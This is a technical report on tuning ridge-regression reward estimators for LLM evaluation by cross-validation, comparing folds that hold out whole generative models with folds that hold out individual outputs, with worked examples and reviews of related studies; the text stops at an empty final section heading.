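# Cross-validation over held-out generative models for tuning reward estimators in LLM evaluation

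## Reward estimators and the data they are tuned on

A reward estimator is a fitted function that predicts how good a language model's output is. Evaluators use one when they have too few trustworthy quality scores to compare models directly. They fit the estimator to the scores they have, run it on unscored outputs, and average its predictions for each model. The estimator also has settings that fitting does not determine. Evaluators usually choose these by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest. They can hold out individual outputs or every output of some models, and the two methods may favour different settings.

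*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) compares twenty systems that summarize news articles. Sixteen are prompted versions of two Gemma 3 language models, and four are simpler systems that extract text from the article. Each combination of base model and prompt counts as a separate model. The number of trustworthy scores ranges from 20 to 800 depending on the comparison. With 200 scores, each summarizer has about ten. If scores lie between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of ten has a standard error of about 0.06, and two good summarizers could easily differ by less than that.

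Buying more scores is the obvious remedy, but experts are slow and expensive. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human ratings are needed when a language model also rates every item cheaply. By Kim's formula, 65 human ratings and 2,000 automated ones match the precision of 200 human ratings, provided the automated ratings account for 70% of the variance in the human ones. Those 65 ratings estimate only one average, so reaching the same precision for each of twenty summarizers separately would take about 1,300 expert reviews.

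### From scored outputs to model values

In this setting, a prompt x is an article with a request to summarize it, and an output m is a summary that one model wrote in response. A label is the quality score that someone gave an output, and an output with its label makes one example. The reward estimator r(x, m) predicts a score from the prompt and the text of the output. Readers can disagree about the same summary, so the estimator is meant to predict the average score the output would get from everyone who might submit that prompt.

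The inputs do not include the model's name. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that a model affects the score only through the text it produces, so a given summary would get the same score whichever system wrote it. This seems reasonable for summaries without a byline. It would fail if readers could see a brand they trusted, or if they gave slow systems lower scores.

The model value is the average score a model would get if the whole target population used it. To estimate it, an evaluator draws n prompts from that population, runs the model on each, applies r to every output and averages:

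value of model a ≈ [r(x₁, m₁) + r(x₂, m₂) + … + r(xₙ, mₙ)] / n

Here mᵢ is what model a wrote for prompt xᵢ. Nobody has to score these outputs, so n can be large. Many models give different outputs on each run, so the evaluator can also run the model several times per prompt and average those predictions. Jin and Syrgkanis use five runs per prompt in a simulated study and one stored summary per article in their study of the twenty real summarizers.

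Averaging over more outputs reduces errors that vary randomly between outputs. But if r overrates everything one summarizer writes by 0.05, that summarizer's estimated value will be 0.05 too high no matter how many outputs are averaged.

### Logs, a randomized experiment and replay

Jin and Syrgkanis draw on three sources of data.

- Logs record ordinary use: the prompt, the model the user picked, the output, the score, and sometimes extra feedback such as preferences between pairs of outputs. They are plentiful. The summarization study uses 2,000 or 20,000 logged records at a time.
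- A randomized experiment records the prompt, model, output and score too, but a random draw picks the model. Overriding users' choices is disruptive and costly, so experiments stay small. These are the trustworthy scores of the opening case.
- Replay means running any of the models again on a stored prompt. It supplies the outputs that users never saw, without scores.

Logs are a problem because users choose models for reasons that also affect the models' scores. Suppose half of readers like short summaries, half like detailed ones, and each reader picks whichever of two summarizers suits them.

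| Summarizer | Score from readers who like short summaries | Score from readers who like detail | Model value | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| Thorough | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |

The thorough summarizer is better for the overall population, but the terse one scores higher in the logs because only readers who like terse summaries rate it. These readers rate honestly, and collecting a million more of their scores would not change the ranking. Model choice is confounded when a hidden trait, here the reader's taste, affects both the choice and the score. Giving the estimator the full text of each summary does not fix this, because a terse summary that scores 0.9 in the logs would score 0.7 with a random sample of readers, even though its text is the same.

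Selection effects of this sort can be large. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same users had previously chosen to give songs on the list. In the main comparison, of 5,400 users, ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. In the roughly 1,700 cases where the same person had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed quite well, so changes of mind alone do not explain the gap. The size of the gap does not carry over to summarizers, because radio listeners also choose whether to rate at all, but the mechanism is similar.

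Random assignment breaks the link between taste and choice. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and replay together are enough to recover model values, because the experiment shows how people score a given output and replay shows which outputs each model would produce. The proof also requires that replay reproduce what the model would have written in real use, and that those outputs fall within the range the experiment covers. The user's hidden traits must influence the output only through the prompt, which rules out long conversations in which the user steers the model. People must score outputs the same way in the logs as in the experiment, and the experiment's prompts must come from the population of interest.

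That proof does not use the logs. They are added afterwards as a large, somewhat biased set of examples that may reduce noise in the estimate. In the summarization study, Jin and Syrgkanis built both the logs and the experiment by resampling one pool of summaries that a language model had scored for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, so the confounding follows rules they set.

### Ridge regression and its penalty

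All of their estimators rest on ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. A program first converts each prompt and output into a list of numbers φ(x, m), the features. In the simulated study the list has 262,144 entries. The predicted score is w·φ(x, m) + b, cut off at 0 and 1, where w holds one coefficient per feature and b is a constant. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimize

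Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·φⱼ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The sum over the training examples measures how far the predictions are from the labels, where yⱼ is the label of example j and φⱼ its features. The term ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients, and α ≥ 0 is the ridge penalty.

With 200 examples and a quarter of a million features, a penalty is almost unavoidable. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains that when features outnumber examples, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce the training labels perfectly. Most of these would predict badly on new text. The penalty selects a solution with small coefficients, and it shrinks the fit more in some directions than in others. Leaving b aside, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized fit along each principal direction of the features by d²/(d² + α), where d² measures how much the training examples vary in that direction. At α = 1, a direction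 with d² = 100 keeps 99% of its fit and a direction with d² = 0.1 keeps 9%, so patterns that the data barely support mostly disappear.

A larger α pulls predictions further from the truth on average but makes them less sensitive to which examples are in the sample. The best compromise depends on the data, so α is a tuning parameter, a setting the analyst chooses by some outside check. Training error, the error on the examples used for fitting, cannot serve as that check. The unpenalized fit has the lowest training error by definition, so an analyst who went by it would always choose α = 0. With so many features, the training error of that fit will normally be zero.

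### Ordinary K-fold cross-validation

Cross-validation judges each candidate on examples that the fitting did not use. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, credit the K-fold form to papers by Stone in 1974 and Geisser in 1975. For ridge regression the procedure runs as follows, in the version that *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives, with 200 examples for illustration:

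1. Shuffle the examples and cut them into K parts, the folds. K is typically 5 or 10. With K = 5, each fold has 40 examples.
2. Take one candidate value of α. Fit the regression on the 160 examples outside the first fold, predict the labels of the 40 inside it, and compute the mean squared error.
3. Do the same with each of the other folds held out in turn, and average the five errors.
4. Repeat for every candidate α and keep the one with the lowest average.

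The analyst then refits on all 200 examples with the chosen α. Seven candidates and five folds require 35 fits, plus the final one. For each candidate, cross-validation uses each example once for validation and four times for fitting.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary least squares, the average error from cross-validation is a better estimate of the fitting method's average error over many training sets of the same kind than of the error of one particular fit. They also show that the usual error bars around this estimate are too narrow, because the folds share training data. In one of their simulations, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. These problems matter less for choosing α, which depends only on how the candidates compare.

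The analysis also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one population, and that future cases will come from the same population. More summaries from the same twenty systems might meet these assumptions, but summaries from a new system might not, which is the reason for holding out whole models.

### The pooling weight

Once the logs join the fit, the analyst has to decide how much they should count. The pooled estimator finds the w and b that minimize

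(1 − λ) × (mean squared error on the experiment) + λ × (mean squared error on the logs) + α‖w‖²

The pooling weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the fit uses only the experiment, and at 1 only the logs. Jin and Syrgkanis write the loss with sums in their main text and with means in their appendix, and the choice changes how much weight each source gets. With 200 experimental examples, 20,000 logged ones and λ = 0.5, means give each source half the weight, while sums give the experiment about 1%. λ is the logs' share of the fitting loss only when the loss uses means, and the rest of this report uses λ in that sense.

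*Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. In the simplest case, with no features, the estimate is (1 − λ) times the experimental mean plus λ times the observational mean. The paper illustrates this with a well-known trial of a job training programme in the 1970s. The 260 people assigned to receive no training later earned about $4,600 on average, while those who received it earned $6,300. A comparison group of 2,490 people from a household survey earned $21,600. Compared with the survey group, the training seems to have reduced earnings by about $15,000 per person. Even λ = 0.1 would raise the estimate of earnings without training to $6,300 and eliminate the estimated benefit.

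That does not mean λ should always be tiny. For two independent means, a short calculation gives the value that minimizes the expected squared error:

best λ = v / (v + u + bias²)

where v is the variance of the experimental mean, u is the variance of the logged mean, and the bias is how far the logs are off on average. Take the terse summarizer, with ten experimental scores, 1,000 logged ones and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. If the logs are off by 0.2, as in the table above, the best λ is about 0.09. If they are off by 0.02, it is about 0.90. Nobody knows the bias in advance, so the formula cannot set λ in practice.

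As with α, training error is no use for choosing λ. For any fixed w and b, the pooled training loss is linear in λ, so its minimum over w and b is concave in λ and always has a lowest point at 0 or 1. An analyst who picks the λ with the lowest pooled loss therefore ends up using a single source, whichever is easier to fit. Without a ridge penalty, training error on the experiment alone is always lowest at λ = 0, because that fit minimizes exactly this error. Training error on the logs alone is lowest at λ = 1, where the fit reproduces the self-selection most faithfully.

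Yang and colleagues therefore split the experimental data into folds. For each candidate λ, they fit on all the logs and all but one fold, then compare the estimate with the held-out fold, where random assignment has removed the confounding. Jin and Syrgkanis do the same, but they put all of a model's outputs in the same fold and compare average scores per model instead of scores for single outputs.

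### Ways of using the logs

The estimators in their study differ mainly in what they take from the logs:

- Experiment only: a ridge regression on the randomized examples, free of self-selection but noisy when the experiment is small.
- Logs only: the same regression on the logged examples, steadier and exposed to whatever bias the logs have.
- Logs plus a correction: the logs-only predictor minus a simpler function that estimates its errors from the experiment, with a tuning parameter between 0 and 1 for how much of the correction to apply.
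- Pooled: a single regression on both sources, with λ as the weight.

Two more variants make six estimators in total. One uses the extra feedback in the logs to compress the features, then fits on the experimental data alone. The other applies pooling to the residuals of the logs-only predictor. In the main study of real summarizers, cross-validation sets the correction strength and the pooling weights, while the experiment-only, logs-only and compressed-feature estimators use fixed default settings, including the ridge penalty.

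## Why holding out models and holding out examples answer different questions

Suppose an evaluator has ten scored outputs from each of twenty summarizers and wants to tune a reward estimator on them. Example-level cross-validation is the K-fold procedure described above. With five folds, each summarizer has about eight outputs in the training data and two in the held-out fold, so the validation error estimates how well the fitted estimator will predict scores for new outputs from models in the training data. Model-level cross-validation instead divides the summarizers into five folds of four and holds out all forty outputs from one fold at a time, so the validation error estimates how well the fitted estimator will predict scores for models outside the training data.

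An estimator can do well on held-out examples and badly on held-out models, or the reverse, because its errors on outputs from the same model tend to go in the same direction.

### Errors that a model's outputs share

Take output j of model a, with score y. The estimator's error on it splits into two parts:

yₐⱼ − r(xₐⱼ, mₐⱼ) = bₐ + eₐⱼ

The offset bₐ is the average error over everything model a would write for the target population of prompts. An offset of 0.05 means that r underrates the model by 0.05 on average. The noise eₐⱼ is the remaining error on a single output, and it averages to zero within each model. It includes differences in readers' taste and differences between the model's outputs that r doesn't capture.

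In *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) use the random-intercept model, which is closely related to this equation. In that model, each observation is the sum of a linear function of its features, an offset shared by its whole cluster, and independent noise. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as the patients of one hospital or, here, the outputs of one generative model. Because the offset is shared, the errors on some observations in a cluster help predict the errors on the rest.

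A reward estimator can use that information even though nobody gives it the model's name, because models have recognizable styles. Suppose one summarizer opens every summary with "This article reports" and no other summarizer does. Suppose also that its summaries score 0.1 higher than r would otherwise predict, because it gets facts right more often than r can tell from the text. Let the phrase have its own feature, equal to 1 when it appears. Leaving the other features aside, ridge regression gives the phrase an average coefficient of

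0.1 × n / (n + α)

where n is the number of training outputs that contain it. With n = 8 and α = 1, the coefficient recovers 89% of the offset. With α = 10 it recovers 44%.

Under example-level folds, the held-out outputs open with the same phrase, so the coefficient corrects their predicted scores too. For this phrase alone, the smaller penalty gives the lower validation error. When the evaluator holds out the whole summarizer, no training example contains the phrase, so its coefficient is zero and the full 0.1 stays in the error at any α. If a new summarizer later opened with the phrase but were less accurate, the coefficient would inflate its predicted scores. A real estimator with a quarter of a million text features can fit many such phrases.

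### Four models and two estimators

In an extreme example, four models have true mean scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. One estimator, the recognizer, identifies the model from its style and predicts that model's average score in the training data. If the training data do not include the model, it predicts the average of the other three. The other estimator, the content scorer, scores the text itself, with some error. Its predictions for the four models average 0.72, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.36, whether or not the training data include them. The table shows the results, ignoring noise, when the evaluator holds out each model in turn.

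| True mean | Recognizer's prediction | Content scorer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.633 | 0.36 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0578 | 0.0032 |

The content scorer wins easily. The recognizer even ranks the models backwards, since removing a good model lowers the average of the rest.

Suppose instead that we hold out examples, that scores vary around each model's mean with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that neither estimator predicts any of this variation. The recognizer predicts the average of a model's n training scores, which has an expected squared error of 0.2²/n = 0.04/n relative to the true mean. The content scorer's error is still 0.0032. Scoring individual outputs adds 0.04 of noise to both errors, so the recognizer has the lower expected error when 0.04/n is below 0.0032, which requires at least 13 training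 outputs per model.

That threshold lies within the range of real experiments. With 200 scores, twenty models and five folds, each model has about eight training outputs, the recognizer's error is 0.005, and the content scorer narrowly beats the recognizer. With 800 scores, each model has 32 training outputs, the recognizer's error falls to about 0.001, and the recognizer beats the content scorer.

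The recognizer is adequate for an evaluator who will only ever compare these four models, because with enough data it outputs each model's average experimental score. But it would predict about 0.55 for a fifth model, however good or bad that model was. Most real estimators presumably rely partly on content and partly on style, and the tuning parameters shift the balance.

### Matching the folds to the use

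Medical researchers ran into the same problem with data from phones and wearable sensors, where each patient contributes many records. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that validation data should relate to the training data in the same way as the cases expected in clinical use. If the tool will diagnose new patients, the analyst should hold out whole patients.

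Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of prediction error if the held-out and training data have the same joint distribution as the future and training data. (This ignores the fact that each training set is slightly smaller than the full one.) Ordinary random folds meet this condition when future observations come from known clusters, even though the observations are correlated. They do not meet it when future observations come from new clusters, because the remaining training data contain more information about a held-out observation than about a future one.

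The theorem implies fairly clearly which folds to use for reward estimators. Example-level folds suit an evaluator who wants to rank a fixed set of models more precisely by running each on more prompts, provided the prompts raise no similar problem. Model-level folds suit an evaluator who will use the estimator on models that were not in the experiment. These include new releases and new prompts for an old base model, since each base model with a fixed prompt counts as a separate model. For example, using the estimator to pick the best of fifty new rewordings of a summarization prompt means applying it to fifty new models.

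A new model can also have an old name, as when a provider updates a hosted language model without renaming it. Rabinowicz and Rosset mention the similar case of predicting for the same cities at a later date, when the city offsets may have changed.

An evaluator can also correct the bias without changing the folds. For methods whose predictions are linear in the labels, including ridge regression, Rabinowicz and Rosset derive a correction to add to the ordinary cross-validation error. When the training and future data otherwise look alike, the bias arises only because held-out labels covary with their predictions more than future labels will, and the correction adds back twice the difference in covariance. To use it here, an evaluator would need to estimate how strongly scores from the same model correlate, and clipping predictions at 0 and 1 would make the result approximate.

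*Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)* (2024) describes holding out whole clusters as the usual method for clustered data, and notes that leaving out single observations gives overly optimistic results for new clusters. Tuning, however, only requires validation to rank the candidates correctly, and *Nonparametric Regression under Cluster Sampling* (2024) is more directly relevant to that. It proves that leaving out one cluster at a time is a sound way to choose a bandwidth, the tuning parameter that sets how wide a neighbourhood a local regression averages over. Hansen had suggested the criterion in 2022 without a guarantee. The proof covers local regressions on clustered data, so it supports model-level tuning of a pooled ridge regression only by analogy.

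The drawback of holding out clusters is that there are fewer of them than there are observations. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026), in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026*, give an example from text classification. They labeled sponsored segments in children's YouTube videos, and the test segments came from channels absent from the training data. They grouped their folds by channel because segments from one channel share vocabulary, products and habits of disclosing sponsorship. They also split a separate set of 504 segments from 154 channels into two halves with no channel in common, and ranked 300 candidate systems on each half. The rankings correlated at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.37 on the three parts of the task. Rare labels with a large effect on the scores probably contributed to this instability. Still, each half had roughly 77 channels, far more clusters than an evaluator with twenty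 summarizers has.

### The argument from structure

Holding out models can be useful even if no new model will ever arrive. If a model affects the score only through its output, as Jin and Syrgkanis assume, then the correct scoring rule, which they call r*(x, m), has an offset of zero for every model. The same holds for a model that was not in the experiment, as long as it produces the kind of text the experiment covered. An estimator close to r* should therefore transfer from one set of models to another. An estimator that predicts well for the models in its training data but badly for others may have learned a stylistic shortcut.

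Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, describe a shortcut of this kind in ecology. Hyenas in a clan influence each other's movements, and each clan tends to keep to its own terrain. In a regression of movement on tree cover, some of the effect of clan habits will therefore appear as an effect of tree cover. Random folds contain the same clans in the same terrain, so the regression looks accurate in validation but may fail on a new clan. In the review's simulations and case studies, holding out whole blocks of data was almost always more appropriate than using random folds for predicting new data or selecting causal predictors.

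Roberts and colleagues go further and recommend blocked folds wherever the data have a dependence structure. Rabinowicz and Rosset cite their review as an example of the common mistake of believing that ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable whenever data are correlated. Their theorem proves Rabinowicz and Rosset right on the narrow question of estimating error for known clusters. It does not address the concern about causal predictors, because a model can lower its error on known clusters by relying on a shortcut.

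Style is sometimes a legitimate predictor. Readers may prefer bullet points, in which case r* itself depends on them. Model-level folds can help separate style that readers value from style that happens to accompany a good model. If several summarizers use bullet points and readers like them in all of them, a positive coefficient learned from some summarizers will also improve predictions for the others. A coefficient learned from a stock phrase that happens to accompany one accurate summarizer will not help in the same way.

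An estimator can transfer poorly to held-out models even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. If one fold happened to contain all four of the extractive summarizers in Jin and Syrgkanis, the training data would include no similar text, and even a sensible estimator might do badly on that fold. Roberts and colleagues warn that blocked folds can remove whole ranges of the predictors from the training data, so that validation requires extrapolation and overstates the error on more ordinary cases.

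Validation also can only choose among the candidates it is given. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a reply to the proposal to hold out whole patients, identifies "an important problem that subject-wise cross-validation does not fix": complex predictors can learn a link between a patient's identity and diagnosis. Holding out patients may expose this link, but the fitting step can still use it. Similarly, if the reward estimator depends on style at every candidate value of a tuning parameter, model-level folds can at best find the value that makes it least dependent.

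### The objection that the models are all known

Jin and Syrgkanis test their estimators on new articles but not on new models. Their summarization study uses 48 articles. For each random seed, they set aside about a fifth of the articles for testing, draw the logs and the experiment from the rest, and test the estimators on the same twenty summarizers that supplied the training data. Holding out models during tuning therefore checks whether an estimator generalizes to new models, which the final test does not require. The appendix that describes the procedure gives no reason for holding out models.

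Holding out whole models can lead to the worse estimator being chosen when only existing models will be scored. In the four-model example, with 40 scored outputs per model, the recognizer's expected squared error on these models is 0.04/40 = 0.001 after a final fit on all the data. Model-level folds would instead select the content scorer, whose error is 0.0032, more than three times as large. The opposite mistake is worse in this example, because using the recognizer on new models gives an error 18 times that of the content scorer. An evaluator who is unsure whether new models will turn up might reasonably accept the smaller loss to avoid risking the larger one. That protection would be worth less if the models were closer in quality.

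Example-level folds would not match the study's target either, because the test articles are new. With 200 experimental examples and about 38 training articles, each article appears around five times, so when a random split holds out a summary, other summaries of the same article will usually remain in the training data. The estimator could then learn that a particular article is hard to summarize well, which would improve its validation results but not its test results. By Rabinowicz and Rosset's criterion, holding out articles together with all their summaries would match the target most closely.

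The objection therefore holds for error estimation, and the best defence of model-level folds in this study is the argument from structure. The study's main outcome, regret, gives that argument some extra support. For each test article, an estimator recommends the summarizer with the highest predicted score, and its regret is how much higher the best summary scores than the recommended one. The recognizer would recommend the same summarizer for every article. Its estimates of the model values could be nearly perfect, and it would still choose wrongly on every article where another summarizer did better. To achieve low regret, an estimator has to respond to what the summaries contain.

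### What to hold out and what to score

Besides deciding what to hold out, the evaluator has to decide whether to compare predictions with labels one output at a time, or first to average both over a model's outputs and compare the averages. With noise of variance σ² that is independent across outputs, the expected squared error for a model with offset b is

- b² + σ² for a single output
- b² + σ²/n for an average over n outputs.

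This can change which estimator has the lower error. Suppose one estimator has an offset of 0.05 but tracks differences between outputs well enough to reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.18. A second has no offset and a noise standard deviation of 0.20. On single outputs, the first has the lower mean squared error, 0.035 against 0.040. On averages of 40 outputs, the errors are 0.0033 for the first and 0.0010 for the second. The second is therefore better for estimating model values, although the first is better at telling a model's good outputs from its poor ones.

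The two decisions are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Score each output | Score averages |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold out some outputs of every model** | Ordinary K-fold cross-validation | Yang and colleagues; Peysakhovich and Eckles |
| **Hold out every output of some models** | Leave-one-cluster-out, as in *Nonparametric Regression under Cluster Sampling* | Jin and Syrgkanis |

In the work outside language models, "output" stands for a person or other unit, and "model" for a treatment or cluster.

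Yang and colleagues, as described earlier, hold out trial participants and score the causal estimate itself. In the version without features, they choose the λ that minimizes

CV(λ) = (1/K) Σₖ [ȳₖ − (1 − λ)ȳ₋ₖ − λo]²

Here ȳₖ is the mean outcome in the held-out fold of the trial, ȳ₋ₖ is the mean in the other folds, and o is the mean in the observational data. The formula contains no predictions for individuals. In simulations with a treated and an untreated group, each fold is about half treated and half untreated. Holding out a whole group would make little sense, because the aim is to estimate the difference between the two groups.

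This procedure set λ at or close to 0 on the job training data described earlier, where the survey group earned far more than the trial's untreated group. Yang and colleagues then adjusted for participants' age, schooling, race, marital status, and earlier earnings and employment. λ then averaged 0.77 over 5,000 random divisions into five folds. They conclude that the method can detect when observational data are valuable.

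The second figure deserves some caution. Even after adjustment, the survey comparison estimated the benefit of training at $4, while the trial estimated it at $1,671 with a standard error of $666. An estimate from one fifth of the trial would have a standard error of around $1,500, so a bias of that size could easily go undetected in the held-out folds. Yang and colleagues also simulated data that resembled this case. The combined estimate had a root-mean-square error of $734, against $647 for the trial alone. With a different survey as the comparison group, λ was even higher, close to 1, and the combined estimate's error was $617, slightly lower than the trial's. A large λ from cross-validation may mean that the logs are good, or that the experiment is too small to show that they are bad.

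Peysakhovich and Eckles (2017), in *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables*, have a different reason to score averages. They consider a company that has run many randomized tests of its product and wants to know how users' behaviour, such as time spent on funny or serious videos, affects an outcome such as satisfaction. Users who watch more of one kind may differ in hidden ways that also affect their satisfaction. Comparing averages across test groups reduces this confounding, because random assignment determines who is in each group. In a group of limited size, however, some of the users' hidden differences remain in both averages. The proposed remedy is to set aside groups whose behaviour barely moved, and the cut-off for doing so is a tuning parameter. They choose it as follows:

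1. Split the users in every test group at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute the average behaviour and the average outcome in each half.
3. For each candidate cut-off, estimate the effects β from the A halves.
4. Predict each B half's average outcome from the A half's average behaviour, and keep the cut-off with the smallest sum of (Ȳᴮ − X̄ᴬ·β)² over the groups.

The two halves of a group received the same treatment but contain different people, so the A users' behaviour can predict the B users' outcomes only through the treatment. If the analyst instead predicted the B users' outcomes from their own behaviour, the same hidden differences would affect both, and a confounded β would look accurate even on held-out data. In 500 simulations by Peysakhovich and Eckles, that ordinary validation error was lowest when almost no groups were set aside, while the error across halves followed the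 true causal error almost exactly and was lowest at a strict cut-off. When they simulated data from the results of 798 test groups at Facebook, the cut-off with the lowest error across halves was close to the best available.

Peysakhovich and Eckles address a problem that also arises in reward estimation. Ordinary validation failed even on fresh data, because the hidden differences that misled the fit also appeared in the validation comparison. A summarizer's style can mislead both the fit and the validation in the same way when folds are split by example. Peysakhovich and Eckles needed the same treatment on both sides of the split to isolate its effect, but an evaluator who wants to expose a stylistic shortcut needs to keep each model on one side.

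Jin and Syrgkanis hold out models and score on averages. This works well for estimating model values, where the offset is the error that matters. It works less well for their main outcome, regret, which depends on how the summaries of a single article compare. Two settings that predict the same averages for the held-out summarizers get the same tuning loss, even if only one of them correctly identifies which summarizer did best on each article.

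## How reward estimators perform on models they have not seen

The four-model example was designed to make the recognizer fail badly on new models. On real systems, the loss ranges from a few points of accuracy to errors so large that a plain average of 50 results does better. The size of the loss depends heavily on whether the new models are stronger than those in the training data. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging pairs of answers or predicting benchmark scores, so it applies to ridge reward estimators only by analogy.

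### Judges trained on older models

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained language models to judge other models' answers and tested whether the training carried over from weak models to strong ones and from strong to weak. These judges serve much the same purpose as a reward estimator, except that they pick the better of two outputs.

The prompts were Olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. Nine models each answered every problem 20 times. Four of them (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) were right in 17% to 26% of attempts. Five newer or larger ones (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B) were right in 42% to 50%. Singh and colleagues then paired correct answers with incorrect ones from the same model and trained each judge on 70,000 such pairs, either from three weak models or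 from three strong ones.

The judges started from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B or Mistral Small 24B, and there were three training recipes:

- supervised fine-tuning, where the judge imitates explanations by GPT-4o that reached the right verdict
- direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns to prefer those explanations to ones that reached the wrong verdict
- both at once.

There are nine judges for each training set. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows average accuracy on problems that were not in the training data.

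| Judge | Weak models' outputs | Strong models' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak models | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong models | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Judges trained on weak models' outputs scored 3.6 points lower on strong models' outputs than on weak models' outputs, and all nine did worse. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges do not generalize reliably to newer models. But the same three base models dropped 3.5 points without any judge training, so a large part of the drop may be unrelated to the training data. Both test sets use the same problems, so problem difficulty does not explain the drop. Perhaps strong models' wrong answers are more convincing.

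Comparing judges on the same outputs is fairer. On strong models' outputs, judges trained on strong models beat those trained on weak ones by an average of 4.1 points, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6. (Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral 24B with DPO in their main text, but their accuracy table gives that gain for Ministral 8B with both methods.) On weak models' outputs, judges trained on strong models trailed by only 1.1 points on average, and three of the nine were ahead.

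These two gaps allow a rough estimate of how much worse the judges do on unfamiliar models. Suppose that training on strong models' outputs adds *a* points wherever the judge is tested, and that training on the same group of models as the test adds *m* points. Then *a* + *m* = 4.1 and *a* − *m* = −1.1, so *a* is 1.5 and *m* is 2.6. By this estimate, the judges do about 2.6 points worse on unfamiliar models. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, where the same calculation gives a drop of about 1 point.

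A drop in accuracy harms tuning only if it changes the ranking of the candidates. For example, an evaluator might have to choose the training recipe, as the tuning parameter, using only weak models' outputs. On new maths problems answered by those weak models, the combined recipe is best for all three base models. On strong models' outputs, DPO alone is better for two of the three, by 1.6 points for Ministral 8B and by less than 0.2 for Mistral 24B. On MMLU-Pro, the combined recipe is best throughout. Choosing by validation on familiar models would therefore give the wrong recipe in two cases out of five, but would lose little accuracy. Each accuracy is based on 2,500 pairs and has a standard error of about one point, so even the larger of the two losses could be noise. The choice of a ridge penalty or a pooling weight might be more sensitive to the change of models than the choice among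 three recipes.

The design also cannot detect an error that shifts the scores of all of a model's outputs by the same amount. Both outputs in a pair come from the same model, so the shift cancels and cannot change the verdict. It does not cancel when an estimator scores outputs one at a time. Some of the strong models are also direct successors of weak ones, such as Gemma 3 after Gemma 2, and may share some of their errors.

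The judges' scores fell more on unfamiliar problems than on unfamiliar models. Judges trained on weak models scored 59.1% on new answers to problems from their training data and 54.5% on new problems. For untrained judges, the difference was only 0.7 points. An evaluator who holds out whole models but uses the same prompts for training and testing would miss this drop.

### Ridge regression on stronger models

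Much larger failures occur in benchmark prediction, where an evaluator runs a new model on a few of a benchmark's questions and uses older models' results to estimate the new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests eleven methods on 19 benchmarks. One method is ridge regression, in which each training example is a model, the features are its results on 50 random questions, and the label is its accuracy on the whole benchmark.

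The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, for two ways of splitting the models. In the first, a random three quarters of the models supplied the training data and the rest were targets. In the second, the weakest half supplied the training data and the top 30% were targets.

| Method | Random targets | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the target's 50 results | 4.8 | 4.6 |
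| Ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Ridge regression, questions chosen by cross-validation | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Plain average with a regression correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The third row is the most relevant to model-level folds because each training example is a whole model, so cross-validation holds out models. For this method, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of questions and kept the one with the best cross-validation result. This selection helped a little when the target models resembled the training models. When the targets were stronger, the chosen regression had nearly three times the error of the plain average. Holding out models is therefore no safeguard if they are all weaker than the models the estimator will be used on.

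Even with the target's results on 200 questions, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, while the plain average was off by 2.0. One likely cause is that the ridge penalty keeps predictions close to the average accuracy of the training models, which were all weak. On 13 of the 19 benchmarks, the regression's error also tended to be larger when the target's pattern of right and wrong answers was less similar to that of the training models (correlation below −0.2).

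A reward estimator should degrade less on unseen models than the benchmark regression does. If the correct score depends only on the text, as Jin and Syrgkanis assume, the same scoring rule applies to every model. The benchmark regression predicts overall accuracy from 50 results, and the relation between the two can change as models improve. A reward estimator would still have to extrapolate if stronger models wrote text unlike anything in its training data.

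### What a few scores from the new model add

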